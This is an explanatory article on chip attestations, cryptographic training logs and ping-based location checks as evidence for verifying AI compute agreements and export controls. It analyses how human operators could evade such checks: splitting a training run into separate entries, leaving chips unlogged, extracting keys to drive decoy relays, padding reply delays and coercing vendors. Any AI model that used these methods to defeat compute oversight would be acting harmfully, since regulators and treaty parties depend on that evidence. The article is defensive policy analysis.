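# Chip attestations and cryptographic training records as evidence in AI compliance disputes

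## What attestations and training records are asked to prove

Chip attestations and cryptographic training records are evidence that computers produce about their own activity. An attestation is a short report, signed by a processor with a secret key in its hardware, that identifies the processor and the software it is running. A training record documents an AI developer's training run, the long computation that turns data into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The record is cryptographic if mathematical methods let an outsider detect a forgery or a later change. AI governance researchers have proposed both as ways for states and regulators to check compliance with limits on AI training, or on where AI chips may go, without reading the code and data of those they check.

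The proposals focus on chips because chips are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations is a measurable but rough proxy for what a model can do. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. In this field, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of it that a job uses.

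### The two sides and the rules between them

The prover is the state, company or data centre owner that operates the hardware and claims to comply. The verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as a regulator, an inspectorate or another state. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use the terms this way for agreements between states, and they note that some agreements make a state both prover and verifier. They also explain that the verifier needs the prover's help because satellite images and intelligence work can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but can't give a reliable picture of the computations those chips run.

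The verifier has to rely on evidence from machines that the prover owns, powers and repairs. An auditor has a similar difficulty with account books that the client keeps. But a chip can hold a secret that even its owner cannot read if the chip's protections work, and much of an attestation's value depends on whether they do.

The evidence might have to show compliance with several possible kinds of rule. One forbids any training run that the prover has not declared. Another allows training up to a ceiling. A third bars the transfer of chips to certain countries or their use on behalf of certain customers. Rules of this third kind already exist. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes an American regulation, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount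 of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Ceilings limit the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps, in a training run. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Developers may cross that threshold, but a treaty could adopt the same figure as a limit. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, a round figure near the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take 10^10 seconds, or about 2.8 million hours, to reach 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take just under twelve days, and a cluster of 1,000 about four months. Real training would take longer because chips run below their peak speed.

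This arithmetic underlies what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The evidence has to show that no forbidden run took place, so its strength depends on how much of the computing it covers. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a run that none of them could finish alone in reasonable time. A verifier who watches only the largest facilities would miss it.

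### Where things stood in late 2026

No international AI agreement in force at the start of December 2026 appears to require attestations. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no limit on compute, and had not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only the European Union's, of 15 May 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents, according to the official wording reproduced in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November,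 the American Treasury secretary reported an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Domestic law is little further along. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check.

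The closest current example is the tracking of exported chips. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in Congress in early December, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips. In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET judged such checks affordable and useful for generating leads, but thought others had neglected the checks' shortcomings. Evidence of what a chip computes will take longer to develop than evidence of its location. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable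 if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

### Hash, signature and commitment

Most of the evidence in this field rests on a few cryptographic operations. One line from an imaginary logbook is enough to explain them: "Run 7, 2,000 chips, 6 days."

A hash is a string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the string is 64 characters long. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the operator of the data centre later changes 2,000 chips to 1,000 in the logbook, anyone who has the hash of the original line can compute the hash of the new one and see that they differ.

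Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who made a record. A digital signature links the record to a particular key. The signer has two related numbers, a secret key and a public key. A calculation with the secret key turns the hash of the logbook line into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made for that line with that secret key. The check doesn't show who used the key, so someone with a copy could sign a false line from anywhere and it would pass. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem for chips that report their own position, since anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be where it is not.

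Now suppose that the operator does not want to reveal the line yet. On the evening when run 7 ends, it sends the verifier only the hash. Weeks later the verifier asks for the line, computes its hash and compares it with the one the operator sent. The hash is a commitment, meaning that it fixes the content of a record at a known time without disclosing it. Because the line is so short, the verifier could try every plausible number of chips and days until a combination gave the right hash. To prevent this, the operator attaches a long random string to the line before computing the hash, and later reveals the string along with the line.

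The commitment must also hold against the person who wrote the record. A dishonest operator could prepare many versions of an innocent line and of an incriminating one, look for one of each with the same hash, and later produce whichever suited them. With SHA-256, the best known general method of finding such a pair needs on the order of 2^128 attempts, roughly 3 × 10^38, which is far more than any computer could make.

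### Four questions for any machine-made record

None of this shows whether the logbook line was true when the operator wrote it, because an operator can hash, sign and commit to a false entry as easily as a true one. A verifier therefore benefits from asking four questions separately, since answering one helps very little with the next.

A record is authentic if it came from its stated source, such as a particular chip. A valid signature is good evidence of this as long as the signing key has stayed secret.

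A hash is nearly enough to show that a record is unaltered, provided the verifier received the hash, or a signature covering it, before anyone had a reason to change the record.

Signatures cannot show that a record is complete, because they cannot reveal that an entry was never made. The verifier needs an independent way to know how many entries to expect, such as a count of the chips in the building or a rule that a report is due every day.

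The literal content of a record is often narrower than the claim the prover uses it to support. The prover needs an argument to connect the two, and even an accurate record can mislead at that step.

In a hypothetical case, a data centre with 10,000 chips operates under an agreement that bars any training run above 10^25 operations. At the end of September, the prover hands over a log with a valid signature. It lists three runs, each on 6,000 chips for ten days. The verifier received a hash of the log's newest entries every evening that month, and all thirty hashes match the log. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, each run used about 5.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the limit. The prover claims that it has complied.

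The log has no entries for the other 4,000 chips. Over thirty days they could have supplied 2.9 million chip-hours, or slightly more than 10^25 operations, just enough for a forbidden run. They could just as well have been idle or awaiting repair. Nothing in the log shows which happened, and a verifier who did not know how many chips were in the building would not notice the gap.

Suppose further that the second run started from the weights that the first produced, and the third from those of the second. On any sensible reading, the three are a single run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the limit, which the prover has divided into three entries. Because each entry is accurate, checking the signatures or hashes would not reveal that the claim of compliance is false.

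The remedies are mostly not cryptographic. A physical count of the chips addresses the missing 4,000. A treaty definition of "run" that includes continued training, combined with access to the starting weights, addresses the split. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the verifier rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they concede that one would be hard to establish.

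### A cluster with 110 missing reports

In a hypothetical dispute, a prover has declared a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each of which must send the verifier one attestation a day. One day, 9,890 attestations arrive and pass every check, but the other 110 do not arrive. The verifier alleges that the prover used the chips whose attestations are missing for a hidden training run, which the prover denies.

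The 9,890 reports provide good evidence that they are authentic and unaltered, but for the other 110 there is no document to test. A missing attestation looks the same whether the chip broke down, the network dropped the message or somebody disconnected the machine on purpose, and telling these apart takes evidence about how often chips fail and in what patterns. Because reports are due daily, the verifier knows how many to expect and can see at once that 1.1 per cent of the cluster is missing, which it could not do with the September log. That count covers only declared chips. If the prover has a second building that it never declared, all 10,000 reports could arrive on time every day and provide no evidence of it.

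The verifier also needs to allege something more exact than "a hidden training run". In one day, 110 chips provide 2,640 chip-hours, or at most about 10^22 operations. That is a thousandth of a 10^25 ceiling, which those chips alone would need nearly three years to reach. If the agreement sets only a ceiling, the verifier must therefore be claiming that the gap was part of something larger, perhaps a run that also used undeclared chips or lasted much longer. If the agreement forbids undeclared runs of any size, a single day on 110 chips would be a breach, and the verifier would have to prove far less.

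## How a chip attests its state, and what the report leaves out

Each of the 9,890 reports that arrived that day came from the same kind of short exchange, in which a chip answers a challenge from a remote computer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines standard names for the parties to that exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9334.

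The chip is the Attester, and it sends Evidence. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the chip can measure itself and sign reliably. A Reference Value Provider, often also the manufacturer, publishes the measurements that acceptable software should produce. The Verifier checks the Evidence against those values under a policy set by the Verifier's owner, and the Relying Party acts on the result.

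An inspectorate could hold both of the last two roles, or it could be only a Relying Party that accepts verdicts from a checking service run by, for example, a cloud company or the chip's vendor. The RFC's Verifier is therefore a narrower role than the verifier of an AI agreement. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls the checking role the appraiser, which avoids using the same word for both.

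### One report from an H100

Nvidia publishes only part of its H100 chip's design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the chip attests its state by intercepting the messages between the chip, its driver and Nvidia's checking tool.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns a unique secret identity key into fuses in each chip's silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training).

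The chip starts by running permanent code, which loads the next layer of firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip also measures the firmware, meaning it computes the firmware's hash. It then combines the secret in its fuses with some of these measurements to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation key and its public counterpart, so changing the measured firmware also changes these keys. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. Each stage measures the next before starting it, a design Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation. Nothing measures the first stage, so the appraiser has to trust the manufacturer about it.

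The appraiser then challenges the chip by sending a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The chip must therefore have signed the report after receiving the nonce. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older, for instance if the chip stored them at start-up. The chip's state may also change immediately after signing.

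Nvidia's tool checks the certificates before it examines the report. There are five: one for the attestation key, one for the device, and three that lead up to Nvidia's root certificate, whose key ultimately authenticates all the others. The tool uses its own copy of the root instead of the one the driver supplies, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and matching certificates. It also checks an Nvidia online service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.

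The tool then requests the report and checks its signature. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of one component or setting, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. A hash alone doesn't show whether the firmware is acceptable, so the tool downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks their signatures through another chain of certificates, and compares the values with the 64 records. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

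If everything matches, the tool reports success, and the user may then set the GPU to accept work. Gu and colleagues describe this last step as the user's choice. Under an AI agreement the user would be the prover, so a failed check would not by itself stop the chip from computing. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, says more generally that a verifier needs some privilege to grant or withhold, because attestations that go into a log nobody reads have no effect.

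### Why the GPU's result depends on the CPU's

A GPU runs whatever work the server's central processor (CPU) sends it, so Nvidia's protected mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. This is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the owner of the physical machine can't read it. Intel and AMD both sell CPUs with this feature. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that in AMD's version, a small separate processor on the CPU measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key derived from the CPU's own fuses.

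A full check therefore has two branches, each with a different company at its root. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and Intel CPUs. The appraiser verifies the CPU's and the GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases the keys that protect its traffic only after the whole chain passes. In the RFC's terms, the server is a composite device, in which a lead Attester gathers Evidence from the other Attesters and passes it on. The lead Attester also reports the device's layout, so the appraiser learns the number of GPUs in a server from the CPU's side.

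The GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings. The virtual machine holds the program and data before they reach the GPU, and it has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. The GPU's signature would still verify, but an approved GPU state would not show that approved software is directing the GPU. The checking tool they studied also runs inside the virtual machine, so its verdict can't be more reliable than that machine. An inspectorate can avoid this second weakness by checking the raw report on its own computers.

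The appraiser also needs some assurance that the CPU and GPU reports belong together. Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be calculated from the same inputs as the CPU's, so that the appraiser can repeat the calculation and reject a mismatched pair. However, a report relayed from a genuine GPU in another building could still contain the right nonce.

They also require a separate report from every GPU, and if one GPU fails, the whole server fails. H100 servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so the 10,000-chip cluster would have 1,250 servers. If the 110 chips that did not report were all in different servers, 880 chips would fail, including 770 that had reported properly. A hospital deciding where to send patient records may want a rule this strict, but an inspectorate counting chips needs the result for each one.

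A large training run keeps many GPUs in constant communication, and how well the links between them are protected depends on the GPU generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other H100s, while the next generation encrypts both. Valid reports from eight H100s therefore do not mean that traffic among the chips had the same protection as their traffic with the CPU.

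### What a valid report establishes

A valid report supports only the conclusion that a key the vendor certified as belonging to a genuine device signed this description of the device's state, and did so after the appraiser sent its challenge. Even this conclusion assumes that nobody has extracted the key.

The 9,890 reports would list each chip's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether protected mode was on. They would look the same whether the chips sat idle all day or ran at full speed. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the total that day could be anything from zero to about 8.5 × 10^23 operations, so the reports can't show whether the chips stayed under a compute ceiling. They would also omit the name of the AI model being trained, the chip's location, and anything about machines that sent no report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*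 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats workload size, the way chips are connected into a cluster, and location as separate problems that each need their own mechanism. Certificates for individual workloads are one proposal for verifying workload size.

The certificate chain also doesn't identify the chip's owner. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to admit only its own healthy laptops to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. An inspectorate likewise needs a list of the declared chips' public keys, preferably one that its staff compiled while counting the chips. Without this list, a prover could reach the daily total by including reports from genuine chips that it had never declared.

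The CPU's report adds a hash identifying the software that started in the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, note that the verifier has to know from some other source how that software behaves. If the operator loads a system with a hidden back door, the CPU signs its hash like any other. An approved training program gives the same hash whether it runs for six hours or sixty days, and whether it starts from random weights or the previous run's weights, unless the CPU also measures the job's settings. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex that matches attestation evidence to individual requirements of security standards, states that it is not a compliance certification.

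### From start-up checks to continuous attestation

The usual practice today is to check a machine once, when it starts, and assume that the result still holds later. But the machine may load unauthorised code after passing, and the start-up check will not detect it. Spina and colleagues call this the attestation gap.

Daily reports can miss changes in a chip's state. Each report has a new signature, but its measurements may still be those from start-up. A GPU could also leave protected mode an hour after Monday's report and return to it before Tuesday's, and the verifier would receive two valid reports.

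The MITRE draft divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers hardware and firmware, much as in the H100 procedure. The image layer covers the software that the machine loads, including the operating system, application packages and model files. The runtime layer, which is new, covers whether the core of the operating system still matches its state at start-up, which programs have started since, and which network connections they have opened. By default the machine gathers runtime evidence every 60 seconds, and missing evidence for two intervals counts as a failure. Each published result has a number that rises by one each time and resets when the machine restarts, so the verifier would learn of a restart between two daily reports. After a restart, the machine must pass the whole check again.

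The verifier's workload grows with the frequency of reports. If every chip in the 10,000-chip cluster sent a report each minute, the verifier would receive 14.4 million a day. The draft leaves deployers to work out whether they can handle frequent reports from every GPU. The draft is also unfinished. The project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, invited comments until 31 August 2026 for use in the next revision.

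For AI training, the runtime layer gives its weakest evidence about the code and hardware that do the training. Spina and colleagues note that measurements of programs may miss code in interpreted languages such as Python, which developers commonly use for AI. They add that evidence of a GPU's behaviour, such as its patterns of memory use, depends on vendor data that has no standard yet. Monitoring also misses an operator who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour. So even minute-by-minute evidence would mostly describe the CPU's side of the server, not the GPU arithmetic that counts toward a compute ceiling.

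MITRE and its partners designed the scheme for customers who run their own software on someone else's computers. The customer writes the runtime rules and supplies part of the list of reference values, which makes sense when the danger comes from the host. In an AI agreement, the prover may be both host and customer, and would then write the rules for its own inspection. To prevent this, the inspectorate would have to write or at least approve the rules.

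The appraiser in this design also runs inside the protected environment or right beside it, and sends out only a signed PASS, ALERT or FAIL. This protects the prover's secrets, but leaves the inspectorate with no evidence to re-examine in a dispute. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured or tampered appraiser could sign false passes, and they recommend adding a hash of its settings to the evidence.

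### Whom the verifier has to trust

The report means something only if all of the following parties do their part.

| Party | What the verifier relies on it for |
|---|---|
| GPU vendor | Silicon and firmware with no hidden way round the protections, safe custody of the root keys, and certificates for genuine chips alone |
| CPU vendor | The same for the CPU, whose report covers the software directing the GPU |
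| Factory that installs the keys | No stray copies of device keys, and no certificate for a key from outside |
| Operators of the revocation and reference-value services | Prompt and truthful answers, the same for everyone who asks |
| Operator of the checking service, if there is one | Verdicts that follow from the evidence |
| Authors and auditors of the measured software | Software that does what its approved description states |
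| Whoever sets the acceptance rules | Rules that fit the agreement, protected from tampering |
| Whoever houses the machines | No physical interference with the chips |

Some of these dependencies are optional. Spina and colleagues distinguish a chain that runs straight to the vendor's root certificate from one that passes through a service run by a cloud provider or the vendor. A single server may use a direct chain for the CPU and a vendor service for the GPU, and the draft requires the operator to disclose which applies. An inspectorate that checks raw reports itself doesn't need the checking service, but it still needs the vendor's certificates.

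The last row of the table causes the most trouble in an AI agreement. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the server's software, but assumes the company will not physically attack the hardware. A commercial customer may find that reasonable, but in a compliance dispute the host is the party under suspicion and may have the help of a state's laboratories. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises but not the same devices on someone else's.

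One side in a dispute may be able to compel the chip vendor to undermine attestation. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip supply chain dominated by a few firms, mostly in countries allied with the United States. In a compliance dispute with China, American law could oblige a vendor to certify a key that exists in no chip, which would let someone produce valid reports for nonexistent hardware. It could also oblige the vendor to revoke the certificates of a compliant Chinese data centre or to sign firmware that reports falsely. None of this would require breaking the cryptography, and each step would look like correct procedure to an appraiser. If both sides used Chinese-made chips, the United States would have the same worry about Chinese vendors.

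Trusted Computing Group considers a similar case, in which a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. A hash alone doesn't help the customer, who can't tell what software it represents. The group proposes publishing the software for anyone to inspect and recording each version in a tamper-evident log. It also notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. When the vendor and operator are separate firms, both must take part in a fraud, but a company that makes the chips it operates would be endorsing its own evidence.

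Two states could reduce the problem. RFC 9334 allows an appraiser to store the keys of individual devices and trust those directly, so an inspectorate that recorded the keys at delivery would not have to accept chips that the vendor certified later. Both states could also keep copies of the reference values and agree on every change. Neither measure would detect a back door in the silicon or a copy of a key kept at the factory, so a state that seriously suspects the vendor of either would gain little from the chips' attestations.

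### Five possible outcomes

For the purposes of a dispute, "pass" and "fail" are too coarse. A report that was due can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What happened | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The report passed every check | The chip's state, within the limits above |
| Invalid | The report arrived and failed a check | Depends on which check |
| Outdated | The signature is good, but the report answers an old challenge or exceeds the permitted age | The chip's state at some earlier time |
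| Unverifiable | The report arrived, but the appraiser could not complete a check | Nothing yet |
| Absent | Nothing arrived by the deadline | That no report arrived |

An invalid report can mean two different things. If the signature is wrong, the report may be corrupt or forged, and it is no evidence of the chip's state. If the signature is right but a hash matches no reference value, the verifier has authentic evidence that the chip was running something unapproved, possibly altered firmware or an update for which the vendor has not yet published a reference value.

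"Outdated" refers to the age of the report, not the firmware. A fresh report of old firmware is invalid if the rules set a minimum version. The appraiser may be unable to verify a report for reasons unrelated to the prover, such as an outage of Nvidia's revocation service or a missing reference file for a driver. Unverifiable and absent reports count as missing attestations, as do outdated reports until a fresh reply comes.

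None of the protections prevents whoever controls the power and the network from stopping a confidential virtual machine at any moment. Asad and colleagues list availability among the things that AMD's design does not try to guarantee.

Security engineers usually treat the last four outcomes as one. Under RFC 9334, a Relying Party treats a device as non-compliant until a good result arrives, and the MITRE draft records a FAIL after two minutes without a response. This does little harm when a bank's computer declines a transaction as a result. The Trusted Computing Group already worries about more serious cases, in which one bad signal condemns hardware worth millions. Accusing a state of breaking an agreement is more serious still, and a log that read FAIL for 110 chips would look the same whether a switch had failed or someone had installed altered firmware. An agreement should therefore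 require the appraiser to record which of the five outcomes occurred for each chip and, if a check failed, which check it was.

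## Checking where a chip is

A valid attestation identifies a chip and its firmware, but not the country where the chip is running. Satellite positioning is a poor way to find out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and that an attacker can fake them. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

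### How delay limits distance

The verifier places a server, known as a landmark, at a location it is sure of. The landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, as in an attestation, and records how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal can outrun light, that time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign. An operator could also use a private radio link, and radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would raise the limit for a 10-millisecond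 reply to 1,500 km.

Suppose a buyer has declared that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from mainland China. If a landmark in the city gets a signed reply from one of them within 10 milliseconds, that chip can't be in mainland China, whichever signal speed the verifier assumes.

Now suppose the reply takes 60 milliseconds. The limit becomes 6,000 km, which includes most of China, but the chip may still be in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow or roundabout connection. An operator can add delay but can't remove the travel time. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence, because a short delay shows that a chip is near a landmark but a long one doesn't show that it is far away. A landmark in Shenzhen would not help to prove that a chip had stayed out of Shenzhen, because an operator with a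 chip there could delay the reply. The verifier can rule out a forbidden country only if the chip replies quickly to a landmark somewhere else.

The precision depends on having a landmark nearby. Alpay and Alpay first timed connections between a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, and 30 public measurement points. The tightest limit on the machine's distance from any of these points was 3,168 km, and the results fitted Reykjavik as well as Sofia. For another machine, they used 169 probes of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide internet measurement network. The round trip to the nearest probe took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. The combined results placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

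One of the 169 probes reported a physically impossible time, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. Under an agreement, a landmark with a false address could make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one, so the verifier needs to control the landmarks or at least confirm where they are.

### Why CSET treats the results as leads

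In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared these checks, which they call ping-based location verification, with physical inspections, other ways of locating a chip electronically, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. They judged how accurate and secure each method was, and whether a regulator could repeat it and verify the result. They found ping checks and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better, so the researchers would use pings routinely and send inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

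They describe the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". An earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure excludes inspectors, the expensive part of CSET's recommendation.

Chips change hands, and a regulator that asks each successive owner where they are may lose track of them. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is elsewhere. It also recommends having a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The study concerns American export controls, but a third-party operator matters even more between rival states, because neither would accept landmarks that the other ran alone.

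A ping can reach only a chip that is switched on and connected. Spare chips in a warehouse don't reply, and neither do chips in a data centre kept offline for security. Alpay and Alpay add that a host can refuse to run the check. As with any missing attestation, the lack of a reply doesn't show which of these happened. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for data centres that are deliberately offline.

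Inspections can also be fooled. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector who only reads serial numbers off labels could miss this, but one who connects to each machine and has its chips sign a new challenge would discover that the dummies had no keys.

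An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a proposal that needs no landmark, in which systems regularly confirm one another's presence. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group together. The verifier would learn that the machines were still together, but not where they were.

### When another device answers

The signature keeps an operator from hiding a chip's move from Kuala Lumpur to China by leaving an ordinary computer in its place. The computer would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the chip to sign it, and the extra distance would make the reply take longer.

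This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's attestation key. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. With the key, a decoy in Kuala Lumpur could return valid signatures on time while the chip worked in another country.

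Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by small manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy out as they can a key. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they get there. The order depends on the chip and on a number called a seed, which the verifier chooses. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later the verifier would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the new result with the stored one. It would use each seed only once so that an operator couldn't replay a recorded answer.

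The test used 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, each running the program ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better of two checks matched the right GPU every time (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

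Those are good results for a first test, but an error rate that looks small among 24 chips matters in a large cluster. At 98.8 per cent accuracy, a daily check of 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120 of them, more than the 110 that went missing in the hypothetical dispute. The interval for paired checks still allows up to 150 errors. The real rate could be higher, because 10,000 chips are more likely to include some that resemble one another. It could also be lower, because a verifier who knows which chip should answer can check the result against that chip's record alone. Tee and Happel did not test that arrangement, or how often a chip outside the register would pass. They also say that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

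Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and mainland China adds only about 20 milliseconds. An operator who made the program finish 0.7 per cent faster than the verifier expected could hide that delay. Tee and Happel name overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to do this, but they report no measurements of how steady the running time is. They also have not ruled out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having it. Registering enough seeds for one check a day over five years, at eight runs per seed, would occupy each chip for about twelve hours before sale.

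Alpay and Alpay map the delays in a GPU by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. They rented five GPUs. On one, an RTX 5090 under full load, the map barely changed over six hours. They tested whether maps distinguish chips on only two GPUs, the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and assigned all 358 processing units to the correct one. But those are different products, with 170 and 188 units, so counting the units would also have told them apart. A smuggler would more likely substitute a chip of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their measurements don't cover this case, and they rely on earlier work by others for it.

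They argue that the fingerprint also prevents relay attacks, since a nearby proxy could not reproduce the chip's map. Their location test for the machine near the 44 km mark doesn't establish this, because the timed reply came from a network port on the server, while the map came from a separate program on the GPU. Hashing the two results together doesn't show that the port and the GPU were in the same place. The map also has no seed, so an operator who recorded it once might be able to send it again.

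### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips, especially to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

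Location checks for AI chips have had some testing. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Alphabet has no motive to deceive itself, so its experience is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against a smuggler. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, partly because chips end up inside servers in complicated installations, where location means little without context.

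*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a November report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately disagreed with its trade group. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account therefore rests on one supporter of the bill, although Nvidia's announcement later that month makes it easier to believe.

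*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version of the bill that its sponsor offered in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Ping checks through trusted landmarks would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or periodic statements from an approved company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls these statements attestations, although they come from the company and are not signed by the chips. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The amendment would not direct it to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

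Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise and was reading the March version, but the June text also uses "periodic".

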